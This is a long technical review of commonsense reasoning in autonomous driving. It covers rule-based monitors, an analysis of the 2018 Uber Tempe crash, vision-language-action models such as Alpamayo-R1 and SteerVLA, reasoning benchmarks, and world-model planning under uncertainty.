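Kimbrell and colleagues also tried running the rules only when the network's estimate of its uncertainty exceeded a threshold. For traffic lights, with noise added to the detector, accuracy rose from 61–79% to 83–96%. The threshold was a percentage of the average uncertainty over the whole dataset, which wouldn't be available to a car mid-drive.

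The test closest to an unfamiliar situation used animals on the road, which the network had never seen in training. On its own, the network detected none of them. With the uncertainty trigger and the rules, the system found 29% of the animal frames in one town and 33% in the other, without false alarms. Overall accuracy rose only from 93% to 95% and from 94% to 96%, because few frames contained animals. Much of the improvement may come from the uncertainty estimate, which was high when an animal was in front of the car.

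It is unclear how far the rules were fitted to the test scenes. Kimbrell and colleagues describe writing rules for each type of scenario, so they certainly had traffic lights and blocked lanes in mind. They don't mention keeping any recordings from the rule writers, and Kimbrell had already published results from some of the same recordings about a year earlier. The study therefore shows that rules can correct errors the rule writers anticipated. The recordings came from a simulator, but the test was open-loop, meaning that correcting an error about a traffic light didn't change how the car drove.

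### Inferring what the cameras can't see

The blocked-lane rule uses abduction, which means inferring the cause that best explains an observation. Here the observation is that cars are moving over, and the inferred cause is an obstacle in their lane. Abduction is less certain than deduction because several causes can have the same effect. Drivers also move over for an ambulance or because their lane is about to end, although Kimbrell and colleagues write that there is "only one explanation" when cars away from a junction change lanes together.

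In *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (2019), Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan applied abduction to road users who disappear from view. They extended the method in *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020). In their main example, a car ahead is indicating right, with a cyclist in front of it and to its right. As the car turns, it hides the cyclist from the ego vehicle's cameras. A system that uses only current detections would then lose track of the cyclist.

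The method first predicts where each tracked object should be in the new frame and measures how much the predictions overlap with the new detections. An answer set program then searches for a set of matches and events that accounts for everything, including the missing cyclist. The cyclist may have gone behind the car, or the detector may have missed a cyclist in plain view. If the predicted position is behind the turning car, the first explanation fits better. In that case, the system keeps the cyclist in its description of the scene, marked as hidden, so that a planner can leave room in case the cyclist reappears.

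Bhatt told Automotive Testing Technology International that the method lets a vehicle understand that "after the car has passed, the cyclist will be visible again". This too is a default assumption, since the cyclist may have stopped, turned off or fallen. The program can only choose among the explanations its authors gave it. A planner should probably treat the hidden cyclist's position as a range of possibilities that grows with time.

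Suchan and colleagues evaluated the method on benchmarks of recorded video, including two for tracking many objects at once. The method interprets the scene and leaves the driving decision to another part of the system, as Kothawade and colleagues point out. These benchmarks therefore don't measure whether a car would drive more safely with it.

### Checking whether a description makes sense

Commonsense rules can also check a perception system's description of a scene. In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) built what she called reasonableness monitors. A monitor compares a neural network's output with general knowledge and reports whether the output is reasonable and why. It needs no access to the network's internals.

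The monitor rejects the description "a mailbox crosses the street". It looks up "cross" in ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts and their relations, and classifies the verb as a kind of moving. Something that moves by itself has to be a person, an animal or a vehicle, and ConceptNet lists a mailbox as an object. If the description adds "in a hurricane", the monitor accepts it, because a hurricane can move objects. Gilpin wrote four such exceptions by hand, for hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods, so another cause, such as a burst water main, would need a new exception.

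Gilpin tested the monitor on 100 descriptions she had written, half of them reasonable, and it misclassified 18. Gaps and errors in ConceptNet caused 14 of those mistakes. For example, the monitor accepted a description of a hamburger crossing the street because ConceptNet classified hamburgers as food and food as an animal. A second version, for driving plans, classified all 24 test cases correctly. The cases were every combination of four traffic-light states, three manoeuvres and the presence or absence of a pedestrian, so the rules could cover them completely, whereas real roads present many more situations.

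She then combined monitors for different parts of a car. In a larger test on nuScenes, she corrupted about half the objects in each frame by changing their labels or sizes. The monitors alone correctly classified 85.6% of objects as sound or corrupted. Accuracy rose to 93.5% when another program reconciled their outputs and gave priority to large moving objects near the car. The share of missed errors fell from 7.3% to 1.7%. Random label swaps are probably easier to catch than a real detector's mistakes, which tend to involve objects that look alike.

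A monitor that checks whether descriptions are plausible can miss errors that sound reasonable. It would pass "a wet road with a shallow puddle" even if the water were a metre deep. It may also reject accurate descriptions of unfamiliar situations that sound absurd, such as a boat travelling down a high street. The monitor can catch nonsense in ordinary conditions, but it will tend to be least reliable in very unusual ones.

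### Could logic have prevented the 2018 Uber death?

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the final report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, which differs from the simpler account that it dismissed her as a false alarm. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never predicted her path correctly. She was not in a crosswalk, and Smart Cities Dive reports that the software therefore did not predict that she would cross. In effect, the software had a default that people cross at crosswalks, with no exception for people who cross elsewhere.

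The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. By then it couldn't brake hard enough to avoid the pedestrian, and Uber had designed it not to make an emergency stop if that would only reduce the force of the crash. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

*Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI* (Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2020) argues that automated logical reasoning could have prevented the death. Uber's software discarded its record of the woman's movement every time it reclassified her, so it kept treating her as stationary. The paper proposes two reasoning programs and a third that decides between them. The first repeats Uber's reasoning and concludes that the car need not brake. The second keeps the movement record even when the object's label changes,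 and concludes that the car will hit her. The third program gives the second conclusion more weight because it rests on several observations, while the first rests on single ones, so the car brakes.

Simplified versions of the two arguments each took about a third of a second to compute, which would have left roughly 4.85 seconds. That would have been enough time to stop, since a car travelling at 44 mph and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 3.3 seconds and 32 metres, and the woman was still some 90 metres away.

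It is much less clear that logic was needed. The two programs reach different answers because only one keeps the movement record, and a conventional tracking program could keep it too. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's assessment of its own fix, but the fix doesn't depend on a logical reasoner.

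Giancola and colleagues also only sketch the proofs, and they say the reasoning software still lacked elements it would need to generate them. They designed the second program after the crash, knowing which object mattered and where the pedestrian was going, and they don't test how often it would brake unnecessarily. Position measurements are noisy, so a parked car can appear to creep forward. Uber had presumably set up its software with false alarms in mind.

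Gilpin's thesis simulates the same crash. In the simulation, the monitors discount the camera system's changing labels, rely on the lidar's detection of a large moving object, and advise the car to slow down and veer. The simulation has a similar weakness, because Gilpin supplied the changing labels for the cameras and a consistent detection for the lidar. In Giancola and colleagues' account of the real crash, the lidar classification was the one that kept changing.

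None of this makes the reasoning wrong. A car should be cautious when a large object approaches its path, whether or not the object is a bicycle, and a rule saying so would have been useful. The rule would also have needed to be able to trigger braking, and the car's designers had restricted emergency braking.

### Exceptions that nobody listed

After the Uber crash, it was easy to add an exception for people who cross outside crosswalks, but nobody can list every such exception beforehand. This is the qualification problem, and it affects even the five-line program for a green light. For example, the car shouldn't proceed if an ambulance is approaching, a power line has fallen across the junction, traffic beyond the junction has stopped, or the road is flooded.

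Exceptions also interact. An officer may wave the car on while a child steps off the kerb, or signal only the next lane to stop. Twenty exceptions form 190 pairs, and engineers would have to decide which exception prevails in each pair that can conflict.

One reply is to choose a more cautious default. The small program treats the path as clear unless perception reports that it is blocked. Engineers could instead require positive evidence that the path is clear, so that an unidentified object or an unreadable surface would stop the car without a rule of its own. This handles many exceptions at once, but the car will also make needless stops, like the Waymo's at the spouting manholes in San Francisco, and such stops are riskier on a fast road.

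Software could instead acquire exceptions from text or experience. Gilpin wrote a program that searched the Massachusetts driving handbook for sentences containing words such as "if" and "because", and turned them into 221 candidate rules. She kept 90 after checking them. In another experiment, a program examined logs from a robot car driving past cones and turned a repeated error into a new rule for the monitor. The handbook only contains exceptions that its authors thought of, and learning from repeated errors means making them first. (Large models learn a far broader range of general knowledge from text and images, though not as rules that an engineer can read.)

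The most practical reply may be to use rules only as checks on another system. If a planner depends on rules alone, a missing exception leads directly to a wrong action. If the rules only check a network, the network may still get that case right. Kimbrell and colleagues claim that this approach will always bring an improvement, but it does so only if the rules are right more often than the network when the two disagree. Suppose the rules overrule the traffic-light network on 100 frames and are right on 70. Because there are only two possible answers, the network was right on the other 30, and the net gain is 40 frames. If the rules were right on only 40, there would be a net loss of 20 frames.

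Designers can limit that damage by letting the rules make the car more cautious but never less cautious. The traffic-light rules that Kimbrell and colleagues print work this way, since they infer red lights but not green ones. Such rules would protect a car whose camera misread a red light, but they would also keep a car waiting at a red light while an officer waved it through.

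## Commonsense reasoning with vision-language models

A large model may have learned exceptions that no engineer wrote down, because its developers first train it on huge collections of text and images. These mention police officers overruling traffic lights, cars stalling in floods and other events that a fleet rarely records. A vision-language model uses this training to write answers to questions about images. A vision-language-action model also outputs a path for the car, often after generating intermediate reasoning called a chain of thought.

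### From camera images to a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model of this kind in detail. As its car approaches roadworks that block part of the lane, for example, the model receives the last two seconds of images from a wide-angle and a telephoto front camera, along with the car's recent motion.

A vision encoder converts the images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. It divides a 448-by-280-pixel image into 640 square patches and condenses them into 160 tokens, each a list of numbers that describes part of the image. Seven cameras would produce 1,120 tokens for every moment, which would slow the model down, so NVIDIA also tried stronger compression. One encoder needed only eight tokens per image, and the paths were as accurate as before. But that accuracy was averaged over general driving data, so it wouldn't show whether the encoder had lost a small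 but decisive detail, such as an officer's raised hand.

The language model then takes in these tokens and generates its reasoning one token at a time. In one of NVIDIA's roadworks examples, the output includes "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers".

A smaller network then produces the path, using both the reasoning and the image tokens. Like the diffusion planner in *RealDrive*, it refines random numbers in stages, ending with 64 pairs of numbers. Each pair gives the car's acceleration and the path's curvature for a tenth of a second, and ordinary equations of motion turn the pairs into positions. For example, a car travelling at 13 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared slows to 12.7 metres per second in a tenth of a second, covering 0.1 × (13 + 12.7) ÷ 2 = 1.285 metres. Repeating the calculation for all 64 pairs gives a path 6.4 seconds long.

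Because the smaller network also receives the image tokens, it can produce a path that doesn't follow the reasoning, so the path may be wrong even when the explanation is correct.

### Why general knowledge might cover unfamiliar situations

A fleet may record very few deep floods, but the web has many photographs of stranded cars and plenty of advice about not driving into water. A model that can connect its camera images with what it learned from the web could stop at a flood even if its driving data and case base contain none. It might also handle new combinations, such as an officer beckoning a car towards water. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) start from this premise in *SteerVLA*, but add that vision-language models lack the experience needed to control a vehicle safely.

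This is still a hypothesis, and it could be wrong for several reasons. Training on driving data may erase some of the model's general knowledge. A flood seen through a windscreen at night may look nothing like a news photograph. The knowledge may also be too vague to use, since a warning about deep water is little help to a car that can't measure the depth.

Even a correct inference may have little effect on the vehicle's path. NVIDIA researchers Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* that "trash bin" and "stalled car" are far apart in language, although a driver has to avoid both. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous, as with "shallow water" and "deep water", which differ by one word but call for opposite actions.

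A direct test of whether learning from general text and images helps in unfamiliar situations would take two planners trained on the same driving data, one with that extra learning and one without, and compare them on situations missing from the driving data. The main published comparisons for Alpamayo-R1 and SteerVLA don't do this. They mostly measure whether generating text before the path improves driving.

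### Teaching Alpamayo-R1 to give reasons

NVIDIA found three faults in the reasoning text of earlier driving datasets. Some of it was vague, such as advice to be cautious, and some mentioned irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather. Some gave causes that appeared only after the driver had acted, because the annotator had watched the whole clip. A model trained on such text may learn to invent causes it can't have observed.

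NVIDIA's own dataset, Chain of Causation, separates what happened before the decision from what happened after. For a sudden event, the decision point is usually half a second before the car changes its behaviour. The annotator watches the two seconds before that point and marks anything that might affect the decision. Only after this step, the annotator watches the next six seconds and records what the driver did, choosing at most one of seven speed decisions and one of eight steering decisions. Finally, the annotator writes a short explanation that links the decision to the marked causes.

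The dataset has 700,000 video segments. People checked roughly a tenth of the labels, and large models such as GPT-5 generated the rest. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade 2,000 samples, and it scored the structured explanations 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 had helped to produce the labels it was grading, so the 92% agreement between its grades and human ones is more reassuring than the higher score.

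NVIDIA selected the clips using rules for 16 types of event, such as a vehicle cutting in, a speed bump or roadworks. The types do not include flooded roads or officers directing traffic. The model therefore learns to link causes to decisions mainly from fairly ordinary events, and in a flood it would have to rely on its general knowledge for the relevant facts about flooding.

### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and action

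Training a model to imitate explanations doesn't ensure that the path it generates matches them. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning. The model generates several explanations and paths for the same scene, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely.

The reward had three parts. A large reasoning model graded the explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference explanation. A simple program converted the path into basic motions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and gave 1 point if the explanation described the same motions and 0 if it didn't. The third part, which NVIDIA calls the safety reward, penalised collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

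NVIDIA tested the effect of each part on its smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. The path error is the average distance from the recorded path.

| Training | Path error | Explanation grade | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| With explanation reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| With explanation and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
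| With all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

The second row shows that rewarding good explanations produced better explanations, but they matched the car's path less often. The path also became slightly worse, so an engineer who read only the explanations would have wrongly thought that the model was improving.

The agreement reward fixed most of this, though about one in six explanations still didn't match the path after the full training. Some of the improvement is to be expected, because NVIDIA trained the model on the same checks it used for the table. Agreement also doesn't prove that the explanation influences the path, since both could follow independently from the images. Most of the fall in close encounters came with the safety reward.

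### What NVIDIA's tests found

In open-loop tests on difficult scenes, a model that output only a path had an error of 0.994 metres over about six seconds. Naming the manoeuvre before the path reduced the error to 0.928 metres, and a full explanation reduced it to 0.868. Just over half of the improvement therefore came from naming the manoeuvre without a reason. In ordinary scenes, the full explanation reduced the error from 0.834 to 0.794 metres.

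These errors are for whichever of six paths turned out closest to the recording. A car has to choose one path in advance, so its errors would be closer to the figures of about two metres in the reinforcement-learning table, which are for the model's most likely path. NVIDIA took its test recordings from different regions than its training recordings, so the places were new to the model, but the kinds of event may not have been.

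Increasing the training data from 100,000 to 2 million video segments also reduced the error by 14%, and using a model with 7 billion parameters instead of 500 million reduced it by 11%. These reductions are similar in size to the 13% reduction on difficult scenes, but NVIDIA measured them on general driving, so the comparison is not exact.

For closed-loop tests, NVIDIA used its simulator, AlpaSim, to rebuild 75 difficult 20-second scenes from real recordings. The baseline model had the same driving data but no explanations.

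| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the car left the road | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| Kilometres between events of either kind | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| Kilometres between close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The improvement in staying on the road is fairly convincing, at around four or five scenes out of 75. NVIDIA also advertises a 25% reduction in close encounters, but that is only about one scene, well within the margins of error. The distance between at-fault encounters barely changed. In a separate comparison, NVIDIA replaced a version that generated the path as tokens with the smaller path network. This roughly doubled the distance between at-fault encounters, from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres, so the way a model generates its path can evidently matter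 as much as whether it generates an explanation.

The simulation also leaves out responses that an unfamiliar situation might require. Other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. NVIDIA excluded events in which the car was more than four metres from its recorded path, because the reconstructed images become unreliable there. A car that turned round to avoid a flooded road would soon be outside that limit.

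NVIDIA also drove a test vehicle in city traffic and reports that it needed no human intervention, but doesn't give the mileage. In the example it illustrates, the car stops at a red light, waits, and turns when the light goes green. The test shows that the model can run in a real car, but provides no evidence about unfamiliar situations.

Most of these tests used NVIDIA's internal recordings, so outsiders can't repeat them. The exception used a public set of questions about driving scenes, on which the underlying vision-language model scored 66.2%, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative tested.

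An outside team has since tested two public versions, Alpamayo-R1 and the later Alpamayo 1.5, on 456 frames from Waymo's long-tail dataset. In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first trained both models further on that dataset, then scored their paths against paths that human raters had judged. Alpamayo-R1 scored 7.05 and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 6.66. After extra training in which the models learned to point at the objects behind each decision, Alpamayo 1.5 moved ahead, with 7.81 to Alpamayo-R1's 7.66. The same extra training raised the score of Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, from 5.37 to 7.54. Much of Alpamayo's initial advantage therefore seems to come from driving-specific training that other models can also be given.

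### SteerVLA and rare events in simulation

SteerVLA divides driving between two models. A high-level model takes the camera image, route and recent speeds, describes the other road users, and writes an instruction such as "decelerate rapidly and cautiously make a slight right adjustment". A low-level model receives the image and the instruction, but not the reasoning, and outputs the path. Gao and colleagues expect the high-level model to keep more of its general knowledge this way, because writing text is closer to its original training than producing paths.

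Another vision-language model generated the training instructions from the car's recorded path and speeds. It was prompted to describe how the car had moved, so the instructions include details such as how hard to brake.

SteerVLA's main test was Bench2Drive, the 220-route closed-loop benchmark that Zhao and colleagues used for VLADriver-RAG. SteerVLA had a driving score of 90.71, compared with 85.94 for SimLingo, the strongest competitor tested. Its average lead grew from 4.77 points overall to 8.04 points on 11 rare types of event, including roadworks, accidents and blocked junctions.

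Using two models with SimLingo's original instructions accounted for 2.87 of the 4.77 points. The remaining 1.90 came from adding detailed instructions and reasoning at the same time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. Rare events may also appear in the training data, so the larger lead doesn't necessarily mean better performance in unfamiliar situations.

Gao and colleagues also tested a version with larger models on recordings of real driving, where its open-loop results were only comparable to those of existing methods. They consider the closed-loop scores more meaningful, with good reason, but the advantage on rare events remains untested outside the simulator.

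### Four ways to fail at a flooded road

When a vision-language-action model drives into a flood, it may have failed to detect the water. It may have detected the water without inferring that the road could be impassable. It may have generated the conclusion that the car should stop, then output a path that continues. Or it may have output the right path too late for the car to stop.

The remedy depends on the failure. Better cameras can't help if the model treats all water as puddles. Improving the model's explanations can't help either if the planned path isn't based on them.

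A driving score usually can't tell these failures apart, so researchers have designed tests that look at them more closely.

### Detecting the object

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models' answers depend on the images they are given. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions about 19,200 frames. Twelve models answered the questions with clear images, with images degraded in 15 ways (for example, by fog, water splashes or lost frames), and with no image. Without an image, the models still gave plausible answers, and their results were comparable to those with clear images.

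Existing datasets help to explain this. DriveBench takes its questions from DriveLM, where "going straight" is the right answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the ego vehicle's future movement. A model could get that score by always choosing "going straight", even without the images. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for their test, but scores on the original questions may be a poor measure of how well a model uses visual information.

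They also found that models mentioned image damage only when asked about it directly. A driving system that relies on such a model would need to prompt it to check for image damage, because the model might not otherwise report that the camera is covered in mud.

DriveBench mainly measures failures to use the image and doesn't test whether those failures would make a car drive badly. The tested models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not apply to current ones, and Xie and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, one of those models, could answer. Still, removing the image is an easy check that developers could run on any new model.

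Bao and colleagues tested detection more directly by asking models to mark the objects that mattered for the next decision. After the extra training, Alpamayo-R1 found the most important object in 69% of cases. But among all the marks credited as finding an object, only 40% were on the object, and the rest were close to it. Alpamayo 1.5 found the most important object in 82% of cases, and 92% of its marks were on the object. A model can therefore name the right hazard without locating it precisely, which matters when the car has to steer round it.

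NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges the underlying problem, which is that imitation training doesn't force the text to match the images, so a model may give causes that aren't in the scene. However, the paper mentions DriveBench only as a set of questions and doesn't respond to DriveBench's criticism.

### Inferring what the object means for driving

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which objects affect the ego vehicle. For example, a junction might have a green light, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing and a car parked at the side. The light is an active cause, because the ego vehicle would behave differently without it. The pedestrian is dormant, because they have no effect now but could within half a second by stepping out. The parked car is a distractor, visible but irrelevant.

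Researchers used 850 scenes from the nuScenes dataset to produce 7,285 questions about what affects the car and what would change if something in the scene were different. They tested ten vision-language-action models for driving and three general vision-language models. Random guessing would score about 46%, because 83.3% of the questions have two possible answers and the rest have four. The best model scored 70.6%, and four of the 13 did worse than chance.

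Chembu and colleagues also compared driving models with the general models they were built from. The driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower. This is evidence against the assumption that general knowledge survives driving training, although the wide range suggests that the loss is avoidable. Chembu and colleagues attribute the differences to how developers designed the later stages of training, especially the rewards, and not to model size.

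Alternatively, a model trained to output paths may retain some of the knowledge but no longer answer questions in the expected format. Scores below chance could be a sign of this, because a model with none of the knowledge should score at about chance.

The answer key isn't perfect either. A language model drafted the description of what affects what in each scene, and human reviewers had to edit 46% of the drafts. The scenes show fairly ordinary driving, so the benchmark measures failures of inference where one would expect models to do better than in unfamiliar situations.

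Bao and colleagues' results on rare events are somewhat more encouraging. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.84 out of 1 for explaining what individual objects meant for the car and 0.80 for combining those meanings into a decision. Alpamayo-R1 scored 0.70 and 0.61. All eight models in the study did better on the first task than the second, which is a concern for situations such as an officer directing traffic beside a flood, where the hard part is combining the two.

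### Acting on the inference

Chembu and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between how many questions a model answered correctly and how accurate its paths were. This is limited evidence that better reasoning doesn't lead to better driving, because with only 10 to 13 models, a correlation would have to be above roughly 0.55 to 0.63 to count as significant. The study also compares different models with each other, which doesn't show whether a given model's reasoning affects its own path.

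Their second test comes closer to that. They told each model that something in the scene was different, for example that the light was red, and compared its new path with a reference path for the changed scene. Most models either overreacted or kept almost the same path.

This might be a failure to act on what the model had inferred, but the cameras still showed a green light. A planner that gave its cameras more weight than a sentence of text would fail the test, though that might be the right priority on the road. Also, 791 of the 1,000 reference paths concern what the car would have done in the past, a format driving models don't normally encounter. Chembu and colleagues describe that part as a stress test.

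In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment, in which SimLingo drove with and without the text. SimLingo normally generates a short description of its intended manoeuvre before the path, but it can skip the description. They repeated the 220 Bench2Drive routes in both modes. The text clearly improved driving on 14.5% of the routes (about 32), worsened it on 23.6% (about 52), and had no clear effect on the rest.

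So the text does influence SimLingo's driving, more often for the worse. Ling and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether SimLingo should generate text at each moment. The share of routes completed successfully rose from 67.3% to 76.2%. A similar network trained for a different driving model raised SimLingo's rate only to 71.6%, which suggests that the value of the text depends on the model as well as the road. The result may therefore not apply to Alpamayo-R1, whose explanations are more detailed and whose developers rewarded agreement between the explanations and the path.

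Developers accept much of this criticism. Tang and colleagues write that a model may describe a scene correctly and still output a poor path, and that its text may justify an action that another part of the system chose. They suggest that written reasoning might be most useful during training, after which the model could drive without it. NVIDIA responded in Alpamayo-R1 with the agreement reward, and it proposes that future versions generate reasoning only in ambiguous or safety-critical scenes.

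Bao and colleagues propose a different remedy, tying each step of the reasoning to a marked object. When they trained Alpamayo 1.5 on the written reasoning without the marking, its path score was 7.10 instead of 7.81. For two other models, the difference was 0.1 to 0.2 points. Marking the objects seems to improve the path, but the experiment doesn't show that the path depends on the written reasoning.

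### Acting in time

The car keeps moving while the model generates text. The table shows how far it would travel at 13 metres per second during one decision. The times come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | Time per decision | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 without reasoning | 0.03 s | 0.4 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.10 s | 1.3 m |
| SimLingo, text only when useful | 0.55 s | 7 m |
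| SimLingo | 1.40 s | 18 m |
| SteerVLA | 2.51 s | 33 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with marked objects | 6.24 s | 81 m |

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds, just under the limit of about 100 milliseconds that NVIDIA considers typical for driving. Reasoning takes 70 of those milliseconds, or 1.75 for each of its 40 tokens. Reasoning twice as long would raise the total to about 169 milliseconds. The object marking that improved Alpamayo 1.5 uses an average of 359 tokens, so in its present form it is far too slow for a moving car.

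Closed-loop scores can hide this problem. Gao and colleagues requested 20 decisions per simulated second from SteerVLA, although each took 2.51 seconds to compute, so the simulator must have waited for every answer. Ling and colleagues measured SimLingo running at about a twenty-eighth of real-time speed. The scores therefore show how well the models drive when the simulation pauses while they compute. Gao and colleagues say they did not try to optimise speed but plan to do so before using SteerVLA on real roads.

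## Hypothetical reasoning: predicting what each action would lead to

A planner that uses hypothetical reasoning needs no stored case or written rule for a flooded road, but its predictions must be roughly right even in unfamiliar situations.

### Three questions about the same water

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, distinguishes between asking what will happen, what would happen if somebody took a certain action, and what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. These questions can have different answers even when they are about the same flooded road. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) applies Pearl's distinction to driving models.

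Suppose a fleet has recordings of 100 human drivers who reached water on the road (the numbers are invented). In 90 cases the water was shallow, and every driver crossed it. In the other ten it was deep. Nine of those drivers noticed the danger and stopped, and one drove on and stalled. So 91 drivers drove on, and about 1.1% of them stalled. That is a good estimate of the risk for the next human driver who decides to drive on.

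It is a bad estimate of what would happen if the ego vehicle drove on. If the car can't tell deep water from shallow and always drives on, it will get stuck in 10 out of 100 cases. The human drivers did better because they responded to signs of depth that the car can't detect. A model that only learns which outcomes usually follow which actions could therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of nine.

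Suppose the car did drive on and stall, and an engineer asks whether stopping would have been safe. The 10% no longer applies, because the stall shows that this water was deep. The engineer has to infer the depth from the stall (abduction) before predicting the result of stopping. The answer comes too late for that drive, but engineers can use it to label the right action for training. Only this last question is counterfactual in Pearl's sense, though, as Oh and Lee point out, driving researchers often use the word for questions about what the car should do next.

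### The planning loop and two ways to choose

The planner proposes several actions. For each one, a world model predicts how the scene would develop over the next few seconds. The planner assigns each predicted outcome a loss, for instance a high one for a collision and a low one for a delay, and chooses the action with the lowest loss. It carries out the first fraction of a second of that action, takes new sensor readings and starts again. This gives it a chance to correct a wrong prediction while the car still has room to react.

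The expected-loss rule extends the earlier break-even calculation for the flood to any number of outcomes, weighting each by its probability:

expected loss(a) = Σ p(s) × L(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible world states s, where p(s) is the probability of each state and L(a, s) is the loss if the car takes action a in that state. The planner picks the action with the lowest total. Under the worst-case rule, it ignores the probabilities and picks the action whose largest possible loss is smallest.

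In the next example, p is the probability that the water is deep, and the losses are again invented.

| Action | Loss if shallow | Loss if deep | Expected loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 100 | 100 × p | 100 |
| Stop | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the expected-loss rule, the car should stop if p exceeds 4%. If the planner used the 1.1% from the recordings of human drivers, it would calculate an expected loss of 1.1 for driving on, and the car would enter the water. With the correct figure of 10%, the expected loss would be 10 and the car would stop.

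The worst-case rule makes the car stop even if p is only 0.1%. The rule doesn't require a probability, but it does require a list of outcomes to consider. The car will never cross a puddle if the list includes a washed-out road under every one, and it will drive straight into deep water if the list leaves that out.

Creeping forward may be better than either driving on or stopping. Suppose it adds a loss of 1 and always reveals the depth in time. The car then crosses if the water is shallow, or stops with a further loss of 4 if it is deep, so the expected loss is 1 + 4 × p. This is lower than the expected loss from driving on when p is above about 1%, and lower than the loss from stopping when p is below 75%. Between those values, a rough estimate of p is enough to choose creeping forward. But creeping forward may not reveal the depth, and the planner can choose it only if it includes it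 among the actions it considers.

The probability of an outcome is least well known in an unfamiliar scene. One network might estimate a 1% chance of deep water, while another, trained on slightly different recordings, estimates 20%. A planner choosing between driving on and stopping would drive on if it relied on the first network alone. If it gave both equal weight, the probability would be 10.5% and the car would stop.

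### How predictions go wrong

A world model typically predicts a short step ahead, then predicts the next step from that prediction, so an early error affects everything that follows. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), current driving models struggle to keep a predicted scene coherent for more than a few seconds because errors build up. The Uber car in Tempe would have needed about 3.3 seconds to stop, so a planner may need predictions about as far ahead as current models can keep a scene coherent.

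*AnyGoal* (2026) reports errors for five learned world models on PushT, a simpler task unrelated to driving. Their mean squared errors were 8 to 23 times as large after 25 steps as after five. This measure squares each error, so the errors themselves grew roughly three to five times, about in line with the number of steps. These results are for the base version of the task, without the researchers' changes.

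*DriveOddsBench* (2026) compares the predictions of eleven video world models with what actually happened. For one model, the offset in the predicted gap to the vehicle in front went from +0.02 after 0.4 seconds to −0.20 after two seconds.

The benchmark also tests whether the models predict a wide enough range of outcomes. If a model generated 16 possible futures from the same starting point and they matched real-world odds, the real outcome would be equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest among the 17. It would fall outside the predicted range in 2 of 17 cases, or 11.8%. The models' rates were 2.38 to 5.20 times as high, or about 28% to 61%. A planner that prepared for the worst of the 16 futures would still meet many outcomes that none of them included.

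Choosing the plan with the best prediction makes prediction errors more harmful, because a plan may look best only because of an error. Suppose a planner compares stopping, at a loss of 4, with 20 paths that all lead into deep water, at a loss of 100. The world model predicts the loss correctly for 95% of such paths and predicts a loss of 0 for the rest. If its errors are independent, at least one of the 20 paths will look harmless in 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of these situations, and the planner will choose it over stopping. If the model were instead right or wrong about all 20 paths together, this would happen in 5% of situations. Real errors probably fall between these two cases, since similar paths tend to produce similar mistakes.

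A low average prediction error does not guarantee good plans. In simulated tasks outside driving, *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that a model's prediction error did not reliably indicate whether a plan would succeed. Most models' success rates also fell sharply when conditions differed even slightly from those in training.

### Driving world models on new plans and roads

In an unfamiliar situation, the right action may be one that no recorded driver took in a similar scene. *Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene* (2026) tests whether models predict the effects of actions that differ from the recorded ones. If the car slows down, for example, a parked car ahead should stay farther away than it did in the recording.

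When the researchers changed the speed, the released models showed at most about a third of the change that real video would show. When they moved the path 0.54 metres sideways, the models showed at most a quarter of the real image motion. If the response scaled directly with distance, a parked car that should end up 12 metres farther away would appear at most about 4 metres farther away. A planner relying on that forecast would underestimate the benefit of braking. In Pearl's terms, these models predict what usually happens better than what would happen if the car acted differently.

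Further training on video with altered timing recovered at most half of the real response. Another repair, which didn't change any learned parameters, let three of the models follow sideways plans that their released versions couldn't. So the weakness may be fixable, at least for new plans in ordinary scenes.

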